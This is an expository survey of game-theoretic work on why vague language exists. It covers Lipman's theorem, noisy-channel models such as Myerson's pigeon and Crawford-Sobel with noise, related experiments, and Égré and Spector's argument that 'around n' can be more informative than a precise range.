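A critic could object that people don't have exact probabilities in their heads. Lipman agrees, but says that the usual models of imprecise belief don't change the conclusion. If a person has a set of probabilities in mind, the best code still draws a sharp line between such sets. For Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, the remaining question is "whether people have a belief in mind at all".

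Context doesn't explain vagueness either, because the cut-off could be sharp in each context. The argument also holds when the two parties see different contexts, because a pure strategy can respond to whatever each of them sees, and the averaging works as before.

People may have trouble remembering all these cut-offs, but Lipman points out that this explains vagueness only if a vague meaning is easier to remember than a sharp one, and no existing model shows that it is. Models that penalize complexity predict that people will have fewer words, not vaguer ones. A smooth curve is also no simpler to describe than a step, because one has to specify the width of the blurred region as well as its location. Vague meanings could still be easy to remember, since people may store a few examples instead of a curve.

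Learning is a more promising explanation of vagueness. The philosopher R. M. Sainsbury suggested that we learn concepts "from the inside, working outwards from central cases". Suppose a newcomer joins a community with a fixed boundary between short and tall. They hear people under 5 foot 5 called short and people over 6 foot 6 called tall, but are unlikely to see the community classify two people just on either side of the boundary. The newcomer will be unsure about everyone in between, so as new speakers replace old ones, a precise word will become vague.

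Lipman finds this plausible for words like "nice", but not for height, because the newcomer could look up the definition and use a tape measure. His reply shows that people could keep the boundary sharp, but they may not find it worth the trouble. Legislators define "child" precisely for legal purposes but still use the word vaguely in conversation.

Lipman's second reply is that if each generation learns a blurrier version of the last one's usage, the word should eventually lose its meaning. He mentions processes that end with cut-offs spread evenly over all heights, which he calls "as uninformative a language as one could imagine". That description is too strong, because such a language still succeeds half the time in the airport game and so keeps two thirds of the improvement that the best two-word code makes over saying nothing. Repeated learning could therefore leave a language that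 is worse than the best one but well worth using.

Another suggestion is that listeners don't know how a particular speaker uses a word. In the epigraph to Lipman's paper, from Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma is asked whether a man is tall. She predicts that her father would say yes, Mr Knightley would say no, and she and Miss Bates would call him "just the happy medium". Lipman models this by letting the speaker's choice of word depend on something that doesn't affect the payoff and that the listener doesn't see, such as where the speaker grew up. The listener then can't be sure what the word means. But Lipman's second theorem shows that the speaker and listener can do at least as well if speakers ignore the irrelevant fact. In the airport game, differences in usage wouldn't last, because any speaker whose cut-off isn't ½ gains by moving it there. In other games they might last, since a new usage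 may not help until listeners expect it.

The postscript describes a related 2013 model by Andreas Blume and Oliver Board, in which listeners don't know which words the speaker has available. The speaker's choice of word then depends on both the state and their vocabulary, and the listener can't separate the two. Lipman counts this as real progress because the word has a precise meaning for the combination of state and vocabulary but only a vague one for the state alone.

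The last suggestion is that vague words combine several dimensions. If you could also compare people's weight at the airport, the best two words might be something like "large" and "small", and "large" wouldn't correspond to any exact range of heights. Lipman replies that the best code would still be precise about combinations of height and weight, while real words aren't. He adds that "tall" seems to involve only one dimension, so this suggestion can't explain why it is vague.

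The second reply applies only in some cases. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, points out that words like "good" and "intelligent" leave open which qualities count and how to weigh them, and he reports that even judgements of who is tall depend partly on the judge's own height. The first reply still applies to all these words. Speakers could agree on fixed weights for "intelligent", and the best code for height does not depend on the speaker's own height unless that matters to the listener.

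### Is random use a fair picture of vagueness?

If a word like "tall" gets its meaning from use, as Lipman holds, then a pure strategy can't be vague, because the listener can work out exactly which states lead to each signal. The obvious remaining way for a language to be vague is for the speaker to choose randomly between signals.

One objection is that this makes vagueness a matter of communication, when the sorites paradox can puzzle someone who is alone. A person sorting a row of colour samples into red and orange will hesitate over the middle ones even if nobody else sees the result. Lipman answers that "tall" means only what people take it to mean. Someone who can't say whether a person is tall can still choose an answer, but doesn't know how most people would classify that person or which description would work best.

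This is a good account of hesitating over how to describe Mr X to a friend. It fits the person sorting alone less well, unless they are communicating with their future self, a use of language that Lipman recognises. But the two selves have a common interest, so the same theorem applies and a precise rule would serve them at least as well.

The view that meaning is use also affects which cases count as counterexamples. In a footnote, Lipman allows a precise language to include random choice if the sender picks from one set of signals for some states and from a completely separate set for the others. A mathematician who writes either $x\le y$ or $y\ge x$ at random therefore still counts as precise, since both formulas belong to the same set. The footnote doesn't cover a speaker who calls a square either a rhombus or a rectangle, because those words also apply to other shapes, so some clear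 cases still count as vague.

The argument holds whether the speaker or something in the world sets the threshold at random, as Lipman says in the postscript. It also holds if each member of a community has a different fixed threshold. In all these cases the overall usage is an average of precise codes, and when both sides want the same thing, it can't do better than the best of them.

Égré and Spector object that if words have meanings of their own, the theorem covers only the vague use of words. They argue that a vague word can convey a speaker's uncertainty, but according to the postscript, this helps only if stating the probabilities directly takes effort.

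### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares the best codes but doesn't show that people will find them. In some evolutionary models of ambiguity, populations settle on codes that are worse than the best one available, and a vague code could survive in the same way. To get from "vague codes are no better" to "the model is wrong", Lipman must also assume that people wouldn't have tolerated a worldwide loss for thousands of years. He admits in a footnote that his own country's failure to adopt the metric system might undercut this assumption.

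The premise is more convincing when vagueness causes a larger loss. In the airport game, the vague "tall" with cut-offs between 1/3 and 2/3 leads to only one extra failure in 108 meetings. Your friend also gains least from choosing the better word near the boundary. The gain is 20 percentage points at a height of 0.6 but only 2 points at 0.51. Speakers therefore have the least reason to be consistent about people near the boundary. The loss was larger in the earlier example of guessing heights, where a coin toss near the boundary raised the expected error by nearly a quarter.

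Franke's *Lipman's Puzzle Revisited* treats the puzzle as a challenge to models of how meaning evolves as well as to models of rational speakers, because the standard evolutionary models predict that communication will become ever more efficient. Speakers and listeners share the same payoff in these models too, so selection also favours sharper boundaries. If something else keeps blurring the boundaries, a small loss of payoff could persist indefinitely. That would explain why vague words are common even though people would not benefit from the vagueness.

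### Three directions for a better model

Lipman believes that people benefit from vague language, and that existing models can't explain why because they leave out some limit on human reasoning. He suggests three places to look for an explanation, starting with the least ambitious.

One possible advantage of vagueness is that it may be easier than precision. A speaker may need more effort to choose the right precise word, and a listener may find it harder to extract the main point from very specific information. But a model in which looking closely takes effort isn't enough to give vagueness an advantage. Suppose that your friend can tell at a glance whether Mr X's height is within 0.05 of ½, but needs an effort to see which side of ½ it is on. Tossing a coin in those cases saves the effort one time in ten and causes only one extra failure in 400 meetings. But your friend would do equally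 well by always saying "tall" in those cases, which is a precise rule. A model would have to make the vague rule itself easier to follow, and Lipman knew of none that did.

The second direction starts from situations that people haven't thought of. Contracts often require someone to take "appropriate care" or to act "with all due speed", because the parties expect circumstances they can't yet describe and don't want to be bound by an exact rule. The philosopher Charles Peirce's 1902 definition of vagueness also refers to cases the speaker never considered. Unforeseen circumstances seem to explain such contract terms well, but the parties to a contract often have conflicting interests, and it is hard to see which unforeseen circumstance would make someone of 183 cm a borderline case of "tall".

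The third and most radical direction is to question whether people's knowledge is precise. In the usual models, whatever people learn tells them that the true state lies in some set, so their knowledge is precise even when it is incomplete. Lipman suspects that people have "a vague view of the world" to begin with, rather than a precise view that they report vaguely. He cites the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1967 of "the utter impracticality of knowing our own minds" in the way that decision theory requires. Savage's example was a ten-word telegram. Someone can do their best to write the most suitable one and then see at once that a friend's suggestion is better. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about $10^{43}$ telegrams, too many for anyone to have compared them all.

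Height is much simpler than this, and people can easily compare two heights. But someone who has just met Mr X may remember him as tallish without having in mind an exact height, or any set of probabilities, that a precise word could report. We can't apply the theorem to such a speaker without specifying the speaker's state, and Lipman knew of no model that did so.

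## Does a noisy channel give vagueness a purpose?

A noisy channel may change a signal or lose it. Lipman's theorem shows that random choices by the sender can't help two people who want the same thing, but it doesn't apply when their interests conflict. Economists have found games with conflicting interests in which both parties gain from a noisy channel, and some of them think vague words help in the same way.

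### An unreliable pigeon

The economist Roger Myerson published the first example of this kind in 1991. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) sets out a version from Myerson (1994), *Communication, correlated equilibria and incentive compatibility*. Two states, A and B, are equally likely. A sender knows which one holds, and a receiver chooses one of three acts. The first number in each cell is the sender's payoff and the second is the receiver's.

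| | Act x | Act y | Act z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

The receiver would like to choose x in A and z in B. But if the receiver believed whatever the sender said, a sender in B would get 0 for telling the truth and 1 for claiming to be in A. The receiver therefore can't trust the claim and chooses y, which gives the receiver 2 in either state, while x and z each give 1.5 on average. The sender then gets 0 in A and 2 in B. Random signals don't help either. A sender in A always prefers the signal that makes x more likely, so any other signal must come from a sender in B and leads the receiver to choose z. A sender in B would therefore avoid that signal too.

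Now suppose the sender can communicate only by carrier pigeon, and hunters shoot it down half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in A but not in B. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state is A and chooses x. If it doesn't, either the state is B, or the state is A and the pigeon was shot down. B is twice as likely, so x gives an average payoff of 1, while y and z both give 2, and the receiver is willing to choose y.

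The sender has no reason to do anything else. In A, releasing the pigeon leads to x half the time and y otherwise, for an average payoff of 1, while keeping it at home would give 0. In B, keeping the pigeon at home leads to y and a payoff of 2, while releasing it would give 1.5 on average. The sender's average payoff over the two states rises from 1 to 1.5, and the receiver's from 2 to 2.25.

This code works only if at least half the pigeons die. If more than half arrived, the receiver would think B so likely after silence that it would choose z, and a sender in B would then gain by releasing the pigeon too. If only 40 per cent arrived, y would be strictly better than z after silence, but the receiver's average payoff would fall to 2.2 because fewer messages would get through.

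The noise is useful because the sender doesn't control it. A sender with a reliable pigeon could copy the hunters by tossing a coin in A to decide whether to release it. If the sender followed the coin, the receiver would have exactly the same information. But a sender in A gets 2 from releasing a reliable pigeon and 0 from keeping it, so the sender would ignore the coin, and the receiver knows this.

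### From lost messages to vague words

*A Game-Theoretic Rationale for Vagueness* (De Jaegher, 2003) builds on this idea to explain why people use vague language. In a Nash equilibrium with a perfect channel, each party knows the other's strategy and therefore knows which signals stand for which states. De Jaegher argues that an account of vagueness has to go beyond such equilibria, and looks at correlated equilibria, in which the parties base their choices on chance events that they observe, perhaps imperfectly. A channel that sometimes fails can play the same role as these chance events.

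*Strategic Vagueness, and appropriate contexts* (De Jaegher and van Rooij, 2011) adapts an example about Romeo and Juliet from the economist Joseph Farrell. Juliet either loves Romeo or is merely fond of him, with equal probability. Romeo can act as if she loves him, act as if she is a friend, or hedge. He gets 3 for the response that fits her feelings, 0 for the one that doesn't, and 2 for hedging. If Juliet loves him, she gets 3 when he acts as if she does, 1 when he acts as if she is a friend, and 0 when he hedges. If she is merely fond of him, she gets 1, 0 and −1 for the same responses. In both cases, she likes hedging least and wants him to believe that she loves him.

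If they don't communicate, Romeo hedges. Unlike the pigeon game, this one has an equilibrium in which Juliet's signal conveys information over a clear channel. Juliet says "I love you" whenever she loves Romeo and half the time when she is only fond of him, and he believes it half the time and hedges otherwise. Juliet then averages 0.75 and Romeo 2.25. De Jaegher and van Rooij find this unsatisfactory because both players have to randomise in exactly the right proportions, although neither prefers one option to the other.

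Noise can give Romeo and Juliet a reason to stick to their strategies. Suppose that when Juliet says "I love you", Romeo hears it 45 per cent of the time and otherwise hears nothing. When she says "I like you", he hears it correctly 52 per cent of the time, mistakes it for "I love you" 20 per cent of the time, and hears nothing 28 per cent of the time. Juliet now does strictly better by being honest, and Romeo does strictly better by acting on what he hears and hedging when he hears nothing. Compared with the equilibrium where they randomise, Romeo's average payoff rises slightly to 2.29 and Juliet's falls to 0.64, but both still do better than without communication.

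Romeo also has to know that the channel is noisy. If Juliet could secretly speak clearly while he made allowances for noise, she would always give him a clear "I love you". De Jaegher argues that the noise can itself be a signal in such cases. Suppose Romeo fails to hear "I love you" two times in three and "I like you" one time in three, but never mistakes one for the other. A Juliet in love gets 1 on average from saying "I love you" and 2/3 from saying "I like you", so she accepts the greater risk of not being heard. A Juliet who is merely fond of him gets −1/3 from either, so she gains nothing by saying "I love you" instead.

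De Jaegher and van Rooij doubt that this describes how people speak. The argument needs a phrase that Juliet uses only when she loves Romeo, but that he sometimes misunderstands. Their best candidate is irony, as when she calls him a "dreadful guy", and they concede that this is closer to ambiguity than to vagueness. The game can't represent the difference between ambiguity and vagueness, because it has only two states and nothing in between.

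They find correlated equilibria more plausible. Juliet might say "I love you" both when she loves Romeo and when she is only fond of him but has just had an excellent evening. Romeo knows how his own evening went, which tells him only a little about hers. If each of them can have just two kinds of evening, the only correlated equilibrium of this sort reproduces the one in which Romeo and Juliet randomise. Better correlated equilibria exist, but they need more complicated cues.

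### Conflict by degrees

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of communication under partial conflict in 1982. The state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver picks a number and wants it to match the state, while the sender wants it to be higher than the state by a fixed amount $b$, the sender's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the number picked and the number they wanted. The sender is like a financial adviser who always wants clients to invest a little more than is good for them.

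The sender can't reveal the exact state in equilibrium, because a sender whom the receiver believed would exaggerate. But the sender can still use a few broad signals. With two signals and a boundary at $K$, the receiver answers $K/2$ or $(1+K)/2$, and a sender at the boundary must be equally happy with both answers:

$$K+b=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{K}{2}+\tfrac{1+K}{2}\right),\qquad\text{so } K=\tfrac12-2b .$$

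If $b=0.1$, the boundary is at 0.3 and the receiver's expected loss is 0.0308. No equilibrium with three different answers exists at this bias, and once $b$ reaches 1/4, signals convey nothing. Conflict therefore makes signals broader but not vague, because "below 0.3" is general but still has a sharp boundary.

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, add errors to this model. With a small probability, the receiver gets a random signal in place of the one the sender chose, and can't tell that this has happened. If $b=0.1$ and one signal in 126 goes wrong, an equilibrium with three groups of states becomes possible:

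| State | What the sender does | Receiver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.04 | Picks any of the other signals at random | 0.10 |
| 0.04 to 0.32 | Always sends one particular signal | 0.18 |
| 0.32 to 1 | Always sends another particular signal | 0.66 |

There are infinitely many signals, so an error almost never produces one of the two particular signals, and the receiver can trust those two completely. Any other signal comes from the lowest group five times in six and from an error one time in six, so the receiver answers with 0.10, although the average state in the lowest group is 0.02.

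That higher answer sustains the equilibrium. A sender at 0.04 would like the receiver to choose 0.14. On a clear channel, the choice would be between 0.02 and 0.18, and the sender would exaggerate to get 0.18. With noise, the choice is between 0.10 and 0.18, which are equally far from 0.14, so the sender gains nothing by exaggerating.

The receiver's expected loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The finer division of the states alone would have cut it to 0.0280, but the errors, and the receiver's uncertainty about whether one has occurred, offset most of that gain. The sender gains by the same amount.

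Blume and colleagues show that a small amount of noise improves on the best equilibrium without noise for every bias below 1/2, except for isolated values such as 1/8 and 1/18. They derive the best noise level, at which the expected loss is $b(1-b)/3$. Even an impartial mediator who passed on the sender's reports could do no better.

| Bias | Loss on a clear channel | Best error rate | Loss at that rate |
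|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.0308 | 0.8% | 0.0300 |
| 0.125 | 0.0365 | 0% | 0.0365 |
| 0.200 | 0.0608 | 6.3% | 0.0533 |
| 0.250 | 0.0833 | 10% | 0.0625 |
| 0.400 | 0.0833 | 19.6% | 0.0800 |

Noise therefore helps most when the conflict is just strong enough to prevent communication on a clear channel. These figures also apply only if the noise is at the ideal level and the parties have found the best way to use it.

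The result doesn't depend on garbled signals. If senders in the lowest group said nothing and the channel occasionally lost other senders' signals, silence would have the same double meaning as in Myerson's example. In both versions the sender divides the states at exact points, and only the receiver is unsure.

### Choosing to be vague

In *Noisy talk*, an error is equally likely to turn a signal into any other, but someone who misunderstands "fairly tall" is more likely to imagine a tall person than a tiny one. Blume and Board (2008), in *Intentional Vagueness*, use a more realistic kind of noise. Signals lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the signal the receiver understands follows a bell-shaped curve around the one sent, so similar signals are easy to confuse.

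The state is either 0 or 1. The receiver's best act is the probability, given what they understood, that the state is 1, and the sender again wants an act $b$ higher than the state. A sender in state 1 always sends 1, because even a fully convinced receiver would choose a lower act than the sender wants. A sender in state 0 could send 0, which is the hardest signal to confuse with 1. Blume and Board call the sender intentionally vague if they send a higher signal instead.

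Suppose state 1 has probability 3/4, the bias is 1/2, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1/2. A sender in state 0 wants the receiver to act as if the two states were equally likely. A signal of 1 would leave the receiver too confident of state 1, and a signal of 0 would usually make them too confident of state 0. In equilibrium, the sender sends about 0.26, and a receiver who understands exactly 0.26 thinks the two states are equally likely.

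If the bias is small enough, the sender in state 0 sends 0 and is as clear as possible. For larger biases, the sender's signal rises with the bias, so vagueness grows with the conflict of interest. Blume and Board prove this only for stable equilibria, those a sender returns to after a small change, and give counterexamples for the others. *Intentional Vagueness* (2014), the published version, reports the same result.

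Noise can make communication possible here too. On a clear channel, the parties can communicate only if the bias is at most 1/2, but with noise they can communicate whenever the bias is below the probability of state 1. If that probability is 3/4 and the bias is 0.6, they can communicate only on a noisy channel. But noise can also prevent communication. If state 1 has a probability of 0.1, the bias is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 1, the parties can communicate on a clear channel but not on the noisy one.

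Blume and Board give the example of central bankers, and quote Alan Greenspan, who said he had "learned to mumble with great incoherence". Their model explains why a speaker might exploit a language that listeners interpret loosely, but not why the language is loose, because they take the noise as given.

Several experiments have tested whether people choose vague messages when interests conflict. In *Hiding an inconvenient truth*, Marta Serra-Garcia, Eric van Damme and Jan Potters (2011) had pairs of players contribute in turn to a shared project. Only the first player knew whether its value was low, intermediate or high. At the intermediate value, the pair did best if both contributed, but the second player would gain by holding back, so the first player had a reason to hide the value. When messages had to name one value, first players often lied by exaggerating it. When they could send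 vaguer messages, they did so for the intermediate value but not for the high one, so the second player could have inferred the value from the message. Second players largely ignored the messages, however, and contributions did not fall.

Marina Agranov and Andrew Schotter's *Ignorance Is Bliss* (2012) studies an announcer who wants a group to coordinate even though the available outcomes give its members unequal payoffs. Ambiguous or vague announcements could help by hiding the inequality. In Daniel Wood's *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness* (2022), senders had an incentive to mislead. They were more accurate overall, and receivers trusted them more, when they could send imprecise messages as well as precise ones. Wood suggests that moderately honest people use imprecise messages to avoid outright lies.

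These experiments show that people use loose messages strategically. But a message such as "intermediate or high" has an exact boundary, so it is general rather than vague in Lipman's sense. The results are better evidence for withholding information than for using words with no exact boundary.

### When both sides want the same thing

Noise can't help when the sender has no reason to mislead the receiver, as when a friend describes Mr X to you. Suppose a channel turns signal $v$ into signal $w$ with probability $\varepsilon(w\mid v)$. On a clear channel, the sender could replace $v$ with a $w$ drawn at random with the same probabilities. The receiver would get each signal exactly as often in each state as on the noisy channel, so the pair would earn the same payoff. By Lipman's theorem, some precise code on the clear channel does at least as well. (If the noisy channel sometimes loses signals,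 the sender must also be able to stay silent on the clear one.) This argument fails in the pigeon game because a sender in A would refuse to randomise.

Bauch proves that parties who have only a noisy channel gain nothing from using vague signals. On any given noisy channel, every code that involves random choice has a precise counterpart that does at least as well.

If heights are spread evenly between 150 and 200 cm and listeners mix up "short" and "tall" one time in ten, the best boundary between the two words is still exactly 175 cm. The listener's best guesses for "short" and "tall" move from 162.5 and 187.5 cm to 165 and 185 cm, and the typical error rises from 7.2 to 10.4 cm.

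Noise gives people with common interests a reason to exaggerate. If a listener allows for errors by moving every guess towards the average, a speaker who wants to be understood will overstate how far the true value is from the average. In *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023), a receiver who is unsure how noisy the channel is also reacts less to signals.

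Blume and colleagues find that it is better to use only a small part of the available signals, so that most errors produce a signal the sender would never send. We recognise many spelling mistakes in the same way. Suppose there are eleven states, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and eleven signals. If errors replace more than one signal in nine with a random one, the parties can't keep all the states apart in equilibrium, but with enough spare signals they always can.

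### Which signals should sound alike

Noise also affects which signal should stand for which state. On a clear channel, swapping the meanings of "short" and "tall" makes no difference. Bauch studies signals with several parts. Noise can change any part, so signals with more parts in common are easier to confuse.

Suppose the four signals are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each digit flips one time in ten. Each signal covers a quarter of the heights between 150 and 200 cm. Without noise, the typical error would be 3.6 cm for any assignment of signals to ranges. With noise, it depends on the assignment:

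| Signals from shortest to tallest | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | 9.1 cm |
| 00, 01, 11, 10 | 9.6 cm |
| 00, 11, 10, 01 | 10.9 cm |

The second code does worse than the first, even though it consistently gives neighbouring ranges signals that differ by only one digit and are therefore the easiest to confuse. This is because one wrong digit can also turn the signal for the tallest range into the signal for the shortest. The first code gives these two ranges signals that are as far apart as possible, which agrees with Bauch's general finding that the most distant states should get the most distant signals.

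Bauch also finds that senders should use the signals for middling states less often as noise increases. In the first code, narrowing the two middle ranges from 12.5 to about 6.5 cm each reduces the typical error to 8.6 cm, and the boundaries between ranges stay sharp.

With enough noise, it can be better to have no signal for some states. Martin Nowak, David Krakauer and Andreas Dress called this the error limit in 1999. In their model, the chance of confusing two signals depends on how similar they are. As Blume and Board summarise the result, the best code uses only a few signals, for the few things most worth communicating.

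Suppose a leopard and a fruit tree are equally common, and communicating about the leopard is worth 10 while communicating about the tree is worth 1. With a single call that always means "leopard", the total is 10. With two calls that listeners confuse with probability $p$, the total is $11(1-p)$, which is larger only if $p$ is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If listeners confuse the calls one time in five, adding a call for fruit lowers the total from 10 to 8.8.

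Longer signals can overcome this limit. If the caller repeats the call five times and listeners go by the majority, the chance of confusion falls from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent, and the second call becomes worthwhile. Models of this kind led to the hypothesis that words first arose as combinations of sounds that were harder to confuse.

*Orangutan information broadcast via consonant-like and vowel-like calls breaches mathematical models* tested one premise of the hypothesis by playing orangutan calls through forest and recording them at increasing distances. The sound degraded, but the researchers detected no loss of information about the caller's identity, context, or population. This suggests that our ancestors may not have needed words to overcome transmission errors.

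Models with noise do better at explaining the sounds that languages use. Blume and Board describe simulations in which Jäger added bell-shaped noise to signals in two dimensions, and the systems that evolved closely resembled the vowel systems of real languages. But this result is about how far apart the signals are, and doesn't give speakers a reason to be inconsistent about who counts as tall.

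### A hostile nature

Frazee and Beaver (2010), in *Vagueness Is Rational under Uncertainty*, defend vagueness in cases where speaker and listener have exactly the same goal. On their account, "Xena is tall" means that Xena's height exceeds some threshold, which the speaker and listener can each only estimate from how they have heard people use "tall".

Frazee and Beaver treat communication as a game in which speaker and listener play together against a malevolent nature. Nature distorts what both players know about heights and thresholds. The speaker and listener try to maximise mutual information, which measures how much the words reduce the listener's uncertainty about the speaker's observation. Frazee and Beaver use standard results from information theory to argue that the pair can guarantee some information if the distortion is limited, and that communication fails if it is too great.

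Random signalling can be strictly better than any fixed rule against an opponent like this. Suppose a sender has to communicate one of two equally likely states by ringing a bell once or twice or flashing a lamp once or twice. Nature knows the sender's strategy and can block either the bell or the lamp. If the sender always uses the bell, nature blocks it, and the receiver guesses and is right half the time. If the sender tosses a coin to choose between bell and lamp, nature can block only half the signals, and the receiver is right three-quarters of the time.

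This doesn't contradict Lipman's theorem, which assumes that the channel stays the same whatever strategy the sender chooses. If nature always blocked the bell, the sender would do best by always using the lamp. The coin helps only because nature responds to the sender's strategy.

But the coin doesn't make the signals vague. One ring and one flash both stand for the first state, and two rings and two flashes both stand for the second, so the sender is choosing at random between synonyms. A speaker who is inconsistent about whether to call people of medium height tall gets no similar benefit, unless someone is trying to exploit the speaker's habits.

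Frazee and Beaver reach their conclusion differently. They call a claim vague if accepting it leaves the listener unable to tell whether some observations are compatible with it. "Taller than 1.8 m" is not vague by this test, but "tall" is, because a listener who accepts that Xena is tall can't be certain whether the threshold for "tall" is above or below 2 m. Once speaker and listener are uncertain about the threshold, vagueness follows almost immediately.

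This describes well how people can use "tall" successfully without agreeing on its limits. But the model assumes uncertainty about the threshold, which is what Lipman wanted to explain. If the two parties could settle on 1.8 m, the listener would learn at least as much from "tall". The model therefore shows that vague words are a sensible way to cope with the uncertainty, not that people benefit from it.

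## Can a vague word tell the listener more than a precise one?

Suppose someone asks how many people were at a party, and you didn't count. You are certain there were between 40 and 100, your best guess is 70, and you are 80 per cent sure there were between 60 and 80. "Between 40 and 100" is safe, but it leaves out your best guess. "Between 60 and 80" is more informative, but has a one in five chance of being false. You could also state your confidence level, which is accurate but cumbersome.

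Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, argue that "around 70" avoids all these problems. It doesn't rule out 85, but the listener still learns that numbers near 70 are more likely than numbers far from it. Frazee and Beaver had defended vague words as a sensible way to cope with uncertainty. Égré and colleagues go further, claiming that a vague word can be more informative than any precise range, even when speaker and listener want the same thing.

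### How a listener interprets "around"

On their account, "around 20" means "within some distance of 20", and nothing fixes that distance. We can call it the tolerance. The listener starts with some idea of how likely each number and each tolerance is, and on hearing "around $n$" discards every combination that would make the statement false. A number $k$ survives with every tolerance that is at least as large as its distance from $n$, so

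$$P(k\mid\text{around }n)\;\propto\;P(k)\sum_{i\,\ge\,|n-k|}P(\text{tolerance}=i).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that we divide the results by their total, so that they sum to 1.

Suppose the listener thinks that every number from 0 to 40 is equally likely, and so is every tolerance from 0 to 20. Of the 861 combinations, 441 fit "around 20". The number 20 fits with all 21 tolerances, 15 with the 16 tolerances from 5 upwards, and 0 only with a tolerance of 20. In general, when the numbers run evenly from 0 to $2n$ and the tolerances from 0 to $n$, the probability of $k$ after hearing "around $n$" is $(n-|n-k|+1)/(n+1)^2$.

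| Number | After "around 20" | After "between 10 and 30" | After "between 0 and 40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| 15 or 25 (each) | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| 10 or 30 (each) | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| 5 or 35 (each) | 0.014 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 0 or 40 (each) | 0.002 | 0 | 0.024 |

The peak at 20 comes from the listener's uncertainty about the tolerance. If both people knew the tolerance was 10, "around 20" would mean the same as "between 10 and 30", and all numbers in that range would be equally likely.

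Égré and colleagues prove that "around $n$" always raises the odds of a number closer to $n$ against a more distant one, even if the listener doesn't start with equal probabilities, provided some tolerance would include the closer number and not the other. If the listener initially thinks 30 is twice as likely as 20, "around 20" makes the two almost equally likely. "Between 10 and 30" would leave 30 twice as likely, because a precise range only removes the numbers outside it.

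The exact probabilities are less certain. Égré and colleagues report that when Ferson and colleagues (2015) asked people for the widest range compatible with "around $n$", the answers were much narrower than 0 to $2n$. Égré and colleagues reply that people probably leave out numbers they consider very unlikely. In the example, the ten outermost numbers together have a probability of only 7 per cent.

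### When a speaker should prefer it

Égré and colleagues assume that the speaker wants the listener's probabilities to be as close as possible to the speaker's own. They measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\sum_k P_{\text{speaker}}(k)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{speaker}}(k)}{P_{\text{listener}}(k)},$$

which is how much more surprised than the speaker the listener should expect to be on learning the true number, by the speaker's reckoning. A divergence of 0 means that the two have the same probabilities.

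In their example the number lies between 0 and 8, and the speaker has seen enough to rule out 0 and 8 and to be fairly confident of 4.

| | 4 | 3 or 5 (each) | 2 or 6 (each) | 1 or 7 (each) | 0 or 8 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's estimate | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Listener after "around 4" | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Listener after "between 1 and 7" | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

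The divergence is 0.65 after "around 4" and 0.89 after "between 1 and 7", so "around 4" is better even though it does not exclude 0 and 8. "Between 3 and 5" would be more informative than either, but the speaker thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that the number is outside that range. A listener who believed "between 3 and 5" would give the numbers outside it a probability of zero, which would make the divergence infinite. The advantage of "around" therefore depends partly on how strictly people interpret "between". If the listener allowed a 4 per cent chance of a number outside the range, the divergence after "between 3 and 5" would be only 0.24.

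A listener can also consider why the speaker said "around 4" and not "between 1 and 7". Égré and colleagues simulate this with six possible signals and nine possible estimates, some flat and some peaked at 4. When the listener takes the words at face value, a speaker with a peaked estimate covering 2 to 6 says "around 4" 25 per cent of the time. After several rounds in which each side takes the other's reasoning into account, the figure rises to 57 per cent. For a peaked estimate covering 1 to 7, it rises from 66 to 94 per cent. Speakers with flat estimates mostly keep using "between".

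This result depends on how the model treats the tolerance. In a standard alternative, the lexical uncertainty model, the speaker has a particular tolerance in mind and first imagines a listener who knows it. Égré and colleagues prove that such a speaker's choice of words depends only on which numbers the speaker considers possible, not on which are likelier. Their own model avoids this restriction because the listener averages over the tolerances from the start. The restriction can also disappear if the speaker cares only about the listener's estimate of the number, not about whether the listener knows what the speaker believes.

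The model doesn't explain why people say "around" when they know the exact number. A teacher who knows there are 19 pupils in class may say "around 20". But the teacher is unlikely to say "around 18", so this use seems to depend on round numbers being easier to handle.

Égré and Spector extend the argument to "tall", which leaves its threshold open just as "around" leaves its tolerance open. Suppose the listener thinks that all heights from 150 to 200 cm, in steps of 5 cm, are equally likely, and so are all thresholds. After hearing "tall", the listener assigns probabilities that rise in a straight line from 1/66 for 150 cm to 11/66 for 200 cm. If the speaker's estimate peaks at 185 cm, these probabilities can be closer to that estimate than those produced by any precise range. The match is still poor, because the listener now thinks 200 cm is the most likely height, although the speaker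 has ruled it out. The match improves if the listener starts with a bell-shaped distribution of heights.

Égré and Spector suggest that for every vague term, there is some situation where it tells the listener more than its precise alternatives, leaving aside explicit statements of probability. That may well be true, but it leaves open how often such situations arise.

### Lipman's reply

These results are compatible with Lipman's theorem because Égré and Spector count a word as vague if its meaning is open, even if speakers use it consistently. In their example, the speaker can follow a fixed rule that assigns one signal to each estimate, saying "around 4" whenever that signal gives the smallest divergence. This is a pure strategy, so Lipman would call the speaker's language precise.

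In the 2025 postscript, Lipman welcomes their account of what a vague statement conveys, but points out that it assumes speakers find it difficult or burdensome to report their probabilities directly. If they don't, his earlier argument about speakers who can't see heights exactly applies too, and a code that draws sharp lines between estimates does at least as well as any vague one.

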